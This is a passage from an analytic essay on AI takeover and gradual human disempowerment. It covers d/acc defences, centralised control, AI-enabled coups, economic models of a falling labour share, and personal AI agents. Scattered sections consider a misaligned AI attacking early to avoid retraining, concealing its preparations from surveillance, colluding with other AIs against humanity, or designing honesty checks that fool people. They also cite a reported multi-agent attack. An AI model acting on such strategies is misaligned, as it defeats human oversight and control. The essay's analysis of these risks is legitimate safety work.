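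Faster construction therefore helps both sides equally only if the lag shrinks as well. The lag might shrink if slower companies can copy the leader's methods quickly, but it might grow if the leader uses its AI to improve itself faster than anyone can copy. Davidson and Buterin are both optimistic about defence, but their reasons are in tension. Davidson's reply works best if building is slow, whereas Buterin expects it to be fast enough to fit filters and sensors nearly everywhere by 2030.

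An attacker could also act before month 36. If it saw that the defences would be ready in month 24, it might attack in month 20, with a lower chance of success. Buterin hopes that the risk of failure would deter it. Whether it would depends on how much the attacker expects to lose by doing nothing. An AI that expected people to discover its misalignment and retrain it could have reason to take the risk.

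### Putting one body in charge

If the outcome depends on the strongest AI, one answer is to let a single organisation build it. *My techno-optimism* discusses a proposal for a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, to do this on behalf of many countries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most mental work.) With no rival close behind, the consortium could take years to test its AI before making it more powerful, without the pressure that leads OpenBrain to cut corners. But if the consortium made a mistake, there would be no second developer whose AI could help. Buterin also points out that a successful consortium would naturally become a minimal world government.

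Another proposal is to use centralised power only once. An aligned AI would carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention that left people in charge of a world where defence was easier and nobody needed to dominate. The AI must be strong enough to change the whole world's security and trustworthy enough to stop when it has finished, and its developers cannot rehearse the act at full scale. They would need to have already solved alignment, which Kokotajlo expects most developers to fail to do.

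A third answer is to watch everyone for signs of danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that people could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever, and somebody would have used it.

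His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over ten years.

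Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies and says that gaining even a little time can help. He does not think this is enough if destruction still has the advantage once destructive and protective technologies have both matured. He also expects little from reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He suggests that halving that number might cut the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10%, because a few attackers could be enough.

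Protection against every such weapon would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. To protect against some technologies, the system would have to be running before anyone invented them.

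He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says he has hardly discussed the drawbacks of his remedies. The student newspaper Cherwell quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He was describing what a general capacity to survive black balls would require, not recommending that governments build it now.

Universal surveillance could make it much harder for a small group to build dangerous AI in secret. Buterin conceded in 2023 that someone would eventually create a superintelligent AI unless a world government could stop every small group working on its own graphics chips. But AI would have to analyse the recordings in Bostrom's system, because people could not watch billions of feeds. If that AI were misaligned, it could conceal its own preparations while tracking everyone who might resist. Surveillance is therefore better suited to catching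 human attackers than to controlling the AI that analyses the recordings.

### When the centre is the danger

Buterin's nine small polls all favoured a ten-year delay to AI over a monopoly on it, which suggests that people distrust centralised control of AI whoever holds it. *My techno-optimism* presents this as a warning to anyone proposing to license a few developers. It raises the possibility that people might prefer to ban extremely advanced AI research and require whatever remained legal to be open source.

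The polls are weaker evidence against central authority than they seem, because the respondents rejected a monopoly over the technology, which is only one of the powers a central authority might have. A ten-year delay for everyone would need someone to enforce it, and the question did not mention who. A person could distrust a government that builds superintelligence and still accept inspectors who prevent anyone from building it.

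Nielsen argues that trustworthy AI would not make such a monopoly safe, because how much power superintelligence confers matters more than whether a person controls it. An entirely obedient system could do enormous damage if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons of mass destruction in the 1980s and 1990s. Kokotajlo's demand that the strongest AI be aligned therefore leaves open whose wishes it should follow.

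Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find, including systems the company later sells to the army. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might stop them. Governments can reduce the danger by buying AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which is hard if only one supplier is allowed.

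Coups and AI takeovers are overlapping risks. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power from them, because they would have to trust the AI during the coup and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time.

Davidson also sees an advantage in keeping several AI projects. If defenders can survive a six-month lag, humanity may be safe even if only one company manages to build aligned AI. If each company had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 30% with a single company to about 83% with five.

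The companies' chances of success are unlikely to be independent. Demski points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AI with similar methods and data, so the same mistake could affect them all. If they all succeeded or failed together, five companies would have the same 30% chance as one. Competition could also lower each company's chance by leaving less time for safety, and several misaligned AIs might join forces against people. Having more developers is a safeguard only if they build their AI in different ways and have enough time to build it carefully.

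### Regulation by treaty

Kokotajlo does not want one company or country to win the race to AGI, and would rather have countries agree on rules for developing it. He concedes that this would create "one hegemon" in a sense, but only in the way that the United Nations Security Council is one, a kind he does not consider dangerous. He thinks such an agreement has a reasonable chance of working even if attack is generally easier than defence, as he believes it is for AI.

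Noah Weinberger, a commenter with a background in political science, replied that the Security Council's five permanent members can veto any resolution they consider a threat to themselves or their allies. The Council is an awkward example because two of those members, China and the United States, are the main competitors in AI. A treaty outside the Council could avoid the veto, but both countries would still have to sign it and let others check their compliance.

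Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about armour, but their views on slowing AI are closer. Buterin thinks a treaty on advanced hardware may be the least intrusive way to slow the most dangerous AI. However, he expects armed forces to seek an exemption. If they won it, the most dangerous projects could continue with fewer civilian competitors able to keep up.

A delay would also help the defenders finish sooner if they used it to start work. In the example above, they need 18 months to install their defences after they catch up with the leading AI. If a treaty held that AI back for 18 months and ordinary engineers could do half of the work in that time, the defences would be ready in month 15 instead of month 24. With only 9 months of work left, the defenders could be almost 27 months behind the leader in AI and still finish before the attacker, compared with almost 18 months without the treaty.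 This calculation covers only defences that people already know how to build.

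## The argument that people can lose power without being attacked

A treaty that gave defenders more time would help only against an attack. The hammer manufacturer who replaced her workers with robots did not attack anyone, and no filter, vaccine or secure program would have kept those workers in their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how many individual decisions could together lead humanity to lose control over its future. Institutions serve people partly because employers need workers, treasuries need taxpayers, armies need soldiers, and songs need singers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

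Being needed by the state has never been a strong protection. States that needed their people still enslaved and murdered many of them. But a regime that failed to meet basic needs eventually tended to collapse, because the people it was ruining also grew its food and guarded its palaces. If AI can do both jobs, a government can neglect its people without the same risk of collapse.

### Workers and customers

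Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how the economy depends on people as both workers and customers. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas each did part of the work, mostly out of self-interest, and she pays for it with money she earns from her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of output for over a century.

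If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers. With less to spend, workers give businesses less reason to make what they want. Businesses could still sell to AI companies, which buy chips, electricity and land, and might eventually sell to AI systems that have their own money. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while nearly all its activity goes into computing that serves no human purpose.

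Firms would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. A surgeon takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy a program for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, while few similar rules apply to AI. Expectations about what AI will be able to do also push firms to adopt it. A student who thinks AI will be doing legal research by the time she qualifies may decide not to study law, and a law firm that thinks the same may stop training juniors. A few years later the firm can't find enough junior lawyers, so it buys the AI, even if the AI is worse than everyone had expected.

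Comparative advantage is a standard reason economists give for doubting that people would become unemployable. Even if machines are better at everything, it pays to leave people the work where the machines' lead is smallest, because the machines have more valuable things to do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted this in an August 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. But he thinks the trouble of employing people could cancel out the gain. Few firms would hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Suppose a person's work is worth £5 an hour to an automated company, but explaining the task, waiting for the result and correcting the mistakes costs £6. The company would lose money even if the person worked for nothing.

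### How wages can rise while influence falls

A simple model shows how workers can become much richer and still lose most of their economic weight. Let K stand for AI capital, meaning computers, robots and the software that runs on them. Let L stand for human labour, which stays at 1. Total output is:

output = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)²

This formula assumes that AI can replace people fairly easily but not perfectly. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what a little extra labour would add to output, which is 0.5 × (0.5√K + 0.5). The labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, is here the wage divided by output, or 1/(1 + √K). The last column of the table shows how much output would disappear if everyone stopped working.

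| AI capital (K) | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2,550.25 | 25.25 | 1% | 2% |

Wages rise about fiftyfold, so workers have good reason to feel that things are going well. But output rises about 2,550-fold, so their share of it falls from a half to a hundredth, which is relative disempowerment. At the start, a general strike would have cut output by three-quarters. By the end, it would cut output by 2%, which the owners of the machines might tolerate for years.

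The falling share also reduces how much land workers can buy, because machines can make more hammers but not more land. If workers and the owners of AI spent the same fraction of their income on land, workers would have half the land at the start and a hundredth at the end, though they would own many more things. Duvenaud told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he expects something like this sequence. People might enjoy cheap goods and luxury apartments for a long time, and the frightening phase would come only after the machine economy had doubled often enough to make land or power scarce.

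These results depend on how well AI can substitute for people. If it is a perfect substitute, so that output = 0.5K + 0.5L, the wage stays at 0.5 however much AI there is, while the labour share falls to 1% when K is 100 and to 0.01% when K is 10,000. If AI and people each need the other, so that output = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), the labour share instead rises towards 100% as K grows, and the wage levels off near 2. Duvenaud complains that most economists stop at models in which machines complement human labour, and do not seriously consider machines that can compete with people at everything.

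The economy could also move from one of these cases to another. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over all human tasks. Many years of rising wages would therefore not prove that workers were safe.

The model does not determine who owns the AI. If ordinary people owned it, they would receive its profits and might not need their wages. Duvenaud responds with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against people living on a small share of AI's income forever. His example is also less gloomy than he suggests, since some aristocratic families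 still have their estates.

### Taxpayers and soldiers

Duvenaud explains political freedom in much the same way. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them and because freedom and private property turned out to be best for growth, with moral enlightenment playing little part. He told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Countries that educated their people and gave them a say had more productive economies and better armies than countries that did not.

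A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. The rulers of these states can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Governments also need people to carry out orders, and soldiers or police officers sometimes refuse. Buterin pointed out that robots would remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict a protest and stop it before anyone gathered. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens to use against the state without help from another AI.

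Norway gives some reason for doubt, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive large revenues that do not come from taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil revenue, including staffing the hospitals, the ministries and the army. Pensioners are another partial exception, since governments work hard for their votes without needing their labour. It is hard to know how long that would last if nobody of any age had economic or military value.

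Elections might continue while people lose power. In his conversation with Wiblin, Duvenaud said he expects politicians to rely on AI advisers at first because the advice is good, and gradually to do little more than pass it on. Candidates would promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge of decisions. Once in office, they would find that they could not keep those promises without falling behind other countries. Voters could vote them out and elect others who made the same promises. He notes that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

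He also thinks that people without work could come to look like a threat. If a universal basic income is their only income, the way to get more is to persuade the government to favour their group over others. Most people today cannot block roads all day because they have jobs. If 30 or 40% of the population had the time, he expects governments would have to restrict protest or collapse. His argument depends on the total budget for basic income being fixed, and he acknowledges that people might campaign together to increase it.

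### Culture that no longer needs people

The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs, habits, art and values. They look at how these spread from person to person. Some, such as a good recipe or a fair way to settle disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but a belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually die out.

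Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian movement whose most devout members gave up violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition did more than celibacy to destroy them, but their ideals made it hard for them to recover.

AI could remove this limit, because AI systems can produce ideas, pass them on and select among them without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, and a more harmful pattern could spread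 in the same way.

People would have good reasons to use AI in their cultural lives. A chatbot can appear to have unlimited patience for someone's problems, which few friends have, and it can tailor a story or a lesson to one person at almost no cost. Each choice may benefit the person who makes it, even if the combined effect is that people influence one another less and machines influence them more. Societies took decades to learn how to handle spam email and addictive social media. They might have much less time to learn how to handle AI companions and propaganda, because companies can test and improve these faster than people can develop habits to resist them.

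Aligned AI would not necessarily stop people from losing power. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait, which many viewers regret watching and many producers know is poor. A producer who switches to long educational videos loses viewers to producers who keep making clickbait. If every producer had an AI that served them faithfully, it would therefore help them make more effective clickbait.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

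Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, the state and culture might keep one another in check. Governments might share out the profits if wages collapsed. Public opinion might restrain governments that no longer needed voters, and people might keep human culture alive by paying for it. Any of these checks could work if only one system weakened, but they are much less likely to work if all three weaken together.

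A policy that helps people can also reduce their power, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone a comfortable income. This solves poverty, but it makes citizens depend on the government for money, when the government used to depend on their taxes. If wages and profits in the worked example are taxed at the same rate, workers supply half of the government's revenue at the start and 1% at the end.

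A state that protects people from manipulative AI has to decide what counts as manipulation, which gives it more control over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power could keep the state in check, but it would also give anyone who can shape voters' opinions more power over the state.

Companies can also use their power in one area to gain power in another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence the law and public attitudes. Most of the largest social media sites now belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. A company that profits from automation can lobby for it, influence how people talk about it, and spend the resulting profits on more of both.

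### Why noticing may not be enough

The hammer manufacturer understood what was happening to her workers, but this did not help them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that gradual disempowerment could be like the approach of a world war, which everyone can see coming but makes more likely by trying to prevent it.

An example from game theory shows how people can lose power without being attacked. Suppose two rival countries each score 3 points if both keep people in charge of their armies and industries, and 2 points if both hand control to AI. If only one hands over control, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each country does better by handing over control, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points, even though both know this from the start. A treaty with a penalty of more than 1 point for handing over control would lead both to keep people in charge, but only if inspectors could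 tell when a general was merely approving an AI's decisions.

AI could help countries negotiate and enforce such a treaty. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is AI that serves people's interests, because it could warn them of what was coming and help them act together. But AI would also intensify the competition that causes the problem, and he does not know which effect would be stronger. Governments might also keep fully obedient systems for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted versions that could not organise an effective protest.

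Kulveit and colleagues conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud told Wiblin there is a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, whether gradually or through a faster takeover. This is a personal guess, and Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in economics and history. The estimate also depends heavily on his values, and he would lower it to 5 or 10% if he thought a flourishing competition among non-human beings was a good outcome.

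### Testing d/acc against gradual loss

Buterin wants d/acc to prevent this kind of loss as well as attacks. In *d/acc* he says the goal is a world that preserves human agency. His idea of agency includes both freedom from interference by other people, governments or superintelligent machines and the knowledge and resources people need to shape their own lives.

His technologies would help, but none completely closes off the economic, political or cultural route. The table shows which harms each could block, which trends it could slow, and what it would leave open.

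| Part of d/acc | Could block | Could slow | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical defence | A company or government cutting off a household's power | Poverty caused by rising energy prices | Falling labour share; a state that does not need its citizens |
| Biological defence | No route of gradual loss | The growth of emergency powers during pandemics | All three routes |
| Cyber defence | Theft of savings by hacking; secret tampering with records | Surveillance of protesters and opponents | Replacement of workers, officials and soldiers |
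| Information defence | Some deception through false claims | Cultural drift away from what people value | Dependence on AI companions; falling labour share |
| Tools for collective decisions | No route by themselves | Failure to agree on a response, in all three | Whether companies and states act on what people decide |

Physical defence is most useful to people who are already losing power. A household with solar panels and a battery gains when electricity becomes expensive, instead of going cold. But it still has to buy some of its food and pay for its land. Generating electricity locally makes it easier to live without a wage for a while, which may be valuable, but it does not restore the influence that came with the wage.

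Clean air and quick vaccines keep people alive, but they don't give anyone a reason to employ those people or listen to them. They could have some political value by preventing emergencies, since a government that never has to control a pandemic has one less reason to track everyone's movements. But it might still track them for other reasons, and AI would make this cheap.

Cyber defence has more effect on the state. A government that wants to predict a protest needs to know who is talking to whom, and good encryption can hide this. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a person show that she qualifies for a public payment without revealing her name, so officials could not easily withhold the payment because of her politics. But the government could ban such tools or pay only people who give their names.

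Better security could even speed up people's loss of economic power. A hospital may hesitate to let AI manage its records and prescriptions for fear that someone will hack the system. If engineers can prove that the software is secure, the hospital has one less reason to keep people in those jobs. A defence against takeover can therefore make gradual replacement easier, though that does not make secure software a bad idea.

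Information defence works best against lies. Community Notes can correct a false claim about a politician, but it can do little for a man who talks to a chatbot every evening because he finds it kinder than his neighbours, since nobody has told him anything false. This kind of cultural change happens through what people enjoy as well as what they believe.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a related problem with the strategy itself. d/acc can last only if people keep building only technologies that meet its criteria, and keep admiring those who do, long after Buterin and his present followers have died. This is possible, since religions, markets and democracy have spread over centuries. But incentives often shape culture, and if AI changes what people earn money and respect for, it could erode the values d/acc depends on.

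The tools for collective decisions come closest to addressing the gradual loss of power, because that loss is partly a failure to act together. Buterin recommends Polis, a system for finding statements that win support across a divided group, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He describes the AI models in his deep funding scheme as "the engine" and the human jurors as "the steering wheel". Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions, which leaves time to think. Such a scheme could let people guide more decisions than they could make one by one.

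Kulveit and colleagues recommend some of the same things, including forecasting markets and faster, more representative democratic processes. They also warn that direct democracy might not serve people better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. Better ways of making collective decisions also help only if a country can act on what it decides. A country might use Polis to agree overwhelmingly that it wanted human teachers and judges, and still give them up a decade later because a rival that used AI was growing faster.

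ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports on an essay Buterin shared in December 2025, in which he treats protection against concentrated power as a key condition for safe technological progress. Adversarial interoperability means making products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, so that customers can leave more easily. It could prevent one company from owning the whole automated economy. But a hundred automated companies would not need human workers any more than one would, and competition might make them replace people sooner.

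### Keeping the ability to resist

A supporter of d/acc can reply that usefulness is only one source of power. Mountains protected the peoples of Zomia from the kings in the valleys, so they did not have to rely on the kings' goodwill. People with secure property, private communications and reliable public information would also be hard to disempower, because they could find out what a government or company was planning, organise against it without being watched, and support themselves while they did so. Gradual disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose the ability to reverse it, and d/acc protects that ability.

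Duvenaud's own forecast strengthens this reply. In the future he thinks most likely, people gradually lose their connection to the state and much of the army becomes automated, and then a coup or an AI takeover removes the power people have left. Decentralised defence might prevent that coup or takeover. People would still have lost a lot of influence, but they would have more time to win it back. Open models running on people's own devices would also make it harder for governments to withhold capable AI from citizens.

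Each part of the reply has limits. Cryptography can stop a thief from taking digital money, but a court or a land registry decides who owns a house, and a government can lawfully tax it until the owner has to sell. Securing property also doesn't help people who have none. If households owned half the AI capital in the worked example, their share of income would stay at about half even when K reached 10,000, but somebody would first have to give or sell them that capital, which is a question of ownership and law. Privacy protects organisers, but also executives who are quietly planning to replace their staff. People with good information can see what is happening, but the information doesn't give them a way to make anyone stop.

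The reply is therefore most convincing if people act early, while companies and governments still need them. They could use their bargaining power to win votes, shares or legal rights that would last after their labour had lost its value. In the worked example, workers who bargain when K is 100 can threaten to take away 17% of output. If they wait until K is 10,000, their wages will be nine times higher, but they can threaten to take away only 2% of output.

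## Giving everyone a capable AI

People who try to bargain while companies still need them will face professional negotiators, lawyers and lobbyists, and most lack both the training and the time to match them. One proposal is to give every person an AI that bargains, votes and watches for threats on their behalf. Another is to have many developers build strong AI, so that no single system dominates. Supporters of both proposals expect people to keep their power if capable AI is distributed widely enough.

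Buterin proposed loyal AI on people's own devices as a defence against persuasion. An assistant that can spot a dishonest argument can also help its user in other ways, such as by identifying a bad employment contract. ForkLog (2026) lists a future in which everyone is "retired" among those he hopes to avoid, so he seems to want AI to increase people's influence as well as their comfort.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a longer case for spreading AI capability. The title refers to the resource curse, and they fear that income from AI will affect governments and large companies as oil income affects rentier states. They propose averting catastrophes with defences such as Buterin's, spreading AI widely, and making institutions more accountable to citizens. Averting catastrophes comes first because they think a disaster, or the fear of one, would lead governments to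 put AI under the control of a few people or organisations.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to computers, which might have remained a tool for large companies and bureaucracies if personal computers had never become common. AI could spread as personal computers did if small businesses could cheaply adapt models using their own knowledge. A plumber might train a model on twenty years of her job notes and sell advice that a general model could not give. Drago and Laine draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners fail because much useful knowledge is local and unwritten.

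The comparison with personal computers is imperfect because their owners could use them without the manufacturer's permission, whereas most people reach the strongest AI through a company's data centre, and the company can change its terms. AI may also weaken Hayek's argument. Once a model contains the plumber's knowledge, a national chain can buy the model and manage her district from head office.

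Drago and Laine accept that people will eventually stop being competitive at most work, but they want to delay this so that more people can first acquire skills, savings and a stake in the AI economy. In April 2025 they thought there were at least a few years left, partly because METR's trend implied that AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. At that time, the length of task AI could handle with that reliability was doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, has since put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the same progress would take about four years.

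### What a personal AI would do

Much of the hope for personal AI draws on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can often settle conflicts by private agreement if bargaining costs little. Suppose a data centre saves its owner £8,000 a year by running noisy fans at night, but costs each of 200 neighbours £50 worth of sleep, or £10,000 in all. The neighbours could pay the owner £9,000 to switch the fans off, and both sides would gain. But if negotiating takes each neighbour £60 worth of effort, which is more than the sleep is worth, nobody will do it. If AI agents negotiate for £1 per neighbour, each neighbour pays £46, including a £45 share of the payment to the owner, and gets £50 worth of sleep.

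In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and check agreements at very low cost. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, explores a similar decentralised future with AGI in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

Easier bargaining helps people only if they have something to bargain with. Neighbours with a legal right to quiet would not have to pay for it, but those without that right would, and some could not afford to. The agent must also work for the person using it. *The Coasean Singularity* points out that much depends on whether agents operate within one platform or across several. An assistant supplied by a shopping site might never mention that another site is cheaper.

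In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI assistant could do more than negotiate for its user. It could invest her savings as skilfully as anyone else's are invested, and warn her when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He thinks that giving everyone such an AI before they lose power would resolve most worries about gradual disempowerment. He spent only about an hour and a half on the post and called his proposals "quick guesses".

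### Can many AIs stay in balance?

A balance among AIs lasts only if several developers stay close to the leader, but small differences in their rates of improvement compound. If two AIs start equal and one improves by 10% a month while the other improves by 8%, the first will be three times as capable after five years. Self-improvement could widen the gap faster. *My techno-optimism* adds that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

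Ethereum shows that people can resist this tendency. Its community has cut the share of its most popular program, Prysm, to below 45%. It has also tried to limit large staking pools, which combine many people's holdings to help run the network, and to spread the machines that run it across more countries. Buterin describes this as an attempt at an old libertarian dream, in which social pressure replaces a competition regulator.

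But Ethereum's task was easier, because its rival programs do the same job and an operator who leaves Prysm gives up little. A company that chose the second-best AI for the sake of balance might lose customers. Even a program with a 45% share could still stop Ethereum from finalising transactions if it failed, because validators holding two-thirds of the stake must agree before a transaction is final. Governments could do for AI what social pressure did for Ethereum, by limiting or breaking up the leading company, but they would have to act while they were still stronger than its AI.

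Ethereum also has separate teams write its programs, which makes it less likely that all the programs contain the same bug. AI companies lack this protection if, as Demski fears, they all train their models in much the same way. He adds that when text from one model gets into another's training data, the second can start to act like the first.

The table shows the effect of a shared flaw, again assuming that each developer has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI. In the middle column, these chances are independent. In the last column, there is a 50% chance that a shared flaw makes every developer fail. Without that flaw, each has a 60% chance of success, so each developer's overall chance is still 30%.

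| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | Chance that at least one succeeds, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

If all the AIs might share a flaw, the fifteen extra developers add almost no protection. Paying a few teams to train AI in unusual ways would help more, as would testing each model for faults already found in others. However, unusual methods may produce weaker AI, and a safe AI that is much less capable than the others may not offer much protection.

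### How far behind would people's AI be?

Kokotajlo objected that in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, loyal AI would come too late to help, if it came at all. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it might matter more whether people could tell if an AI was aligned. An assistant that only seems loyal could be worse than no assistant, because its user would trust it.

Open-weight models are the obvious basis for a personal AI, since a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They are still weaker than the best closed models. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. The same month, Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of other open-weight models, SiliconANGLE reported.

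A race between attackers and defenders depends on how many months one side is behind, and a gap of about 12 points does not convert directly into months. The 4.2-month doubling time gives a rough idea of the effect of a delay. If both kinds of model improve at that rate, an AI that is three months behind can handle tasks about 61% as long as the leader can, falling to 37% at six months and 14% at a year. A defender could therefore have a model that was good by last year's standards and still be unable to follow what an attacker's AI was doing.

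The defenders' delay is also longer than the gap between published models. Suppose a company uses a new AI privately for three months before releasing it, open-weight developers take six months to match it, and people take three more months to put the open model to work. The defenders are then a year behind. If defences take 18 months to build and an attack takes 36 months to prepare, as assumed earlier, the defenders finish in month 30, six months before the attack. If AI halves both of those times but the year's delay stays the same, they finish in month 21, three months after the attack.

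Two sides with the same model would not be equal either, because a company can run thousands of copies for longer on every problem. An AI that ran locally would also usually be smaller, since the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects a cheap personal model to lose a legal dispute against a company's best model running at full power.

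Greenblatt thinks it would be very hard to keep open-source AI competitive with the big companies, and that forcing those companies to publish their strongest models would be dangerous. He would instead require them to let outsiders customise the models, which he calls "mandatory interoperability". A company would keep its model but give other firms deep enough access to retrain it, or deposit a copy with secure third parties that provide this access. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. He compares this to Chromium, the shared software on which several companies build their own web browsers.

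This would reduce the delay and let AI companies keep most of their profits. The public would still have no access to models that a company had not yet released, which is why Greenblatt also wants more frequent releases. It would also give up one of the main attractions of local AI, because somebody else would own the computers and could switch the assistant off.

### Whose side would the other AIs take?

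A balance among AIs protects people only if the AIs do not join forces against them. Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and share the gains.

A commenter called GideonF replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with people. Suppose three AIs could take over and each get about 33% of the future. Humanity might offer one of them 80% for help in defeating the other two. If the three-way takeover were certain to succeed, the AI should accept only if it thought it had more than a 42% chance of winning and receiving its 80%, since 0.42 × 80% is about 33%. The less the AIs trusted one another, the better humanity's offer would look.

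Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought such a deal would be worthless to people because they could not enforce it. Once the friendly AI had won, it would no longer need its human allies and could take their 20% as well. People might ask it for tools to check its honesty, but it could design those tools to fool them. Finnveden agreed that an alliance against humanity was not certain, but he doubted that people would credibly offer so much of the future.

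The economist Tyler Cowen thinks a worldwide alliance of AIs is unlikely, since those in China and America would probably not cooperate much. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which is some evidence that AI agents can already work together without permission. But these agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation, so the attack is weak evidence of whether rival AIs would cooperate. A deal with one AI is more promising if people make it while they still control the electricity and the computers, because they could then punish cheating.

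### What governments would allow

The 80,000 Hours summary of Duvenaud's interview warns that governments may keep the most capable models for themselves. They may fear coups as well as protests, and it is hard to make an AI that is useful for protests but not for coups. An AI that can find volunteers, keep their plans private and coordinate when and where they meet could do so for strikers or for an armed gang.

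Drago and Laine answer that if clean air, secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA made misuse much less dangerous, a government would find it harder to claim that only officials could safely use strong AI. This is a good reason to combine d/acc with wider access, though it would not persuade a government whose real concern was the protest.

Greenblatt would keep narrow restrictions on biological weapons and similar dangers, and stop AI companies from using their terms of service to control anything else. A commenter on his post doubted that the restrictions would stay narrow. A government could ask that every assistant obey the law before its user, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that "the powers that be" are not a single group. Parties, courts and companies want different things, and if several of them had strong AI, some would resist such a change. That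 reply is more reassuring in countries where the opposition can still win elections.

### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

People might still lose their influence even if everyone had an aligned, obedient AI representative. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) imagines that everyone has a superintelligence that obeys only them, while companies and governments have stronger ones. He expects competition to make everyone hand over their decisions to AI anyway.

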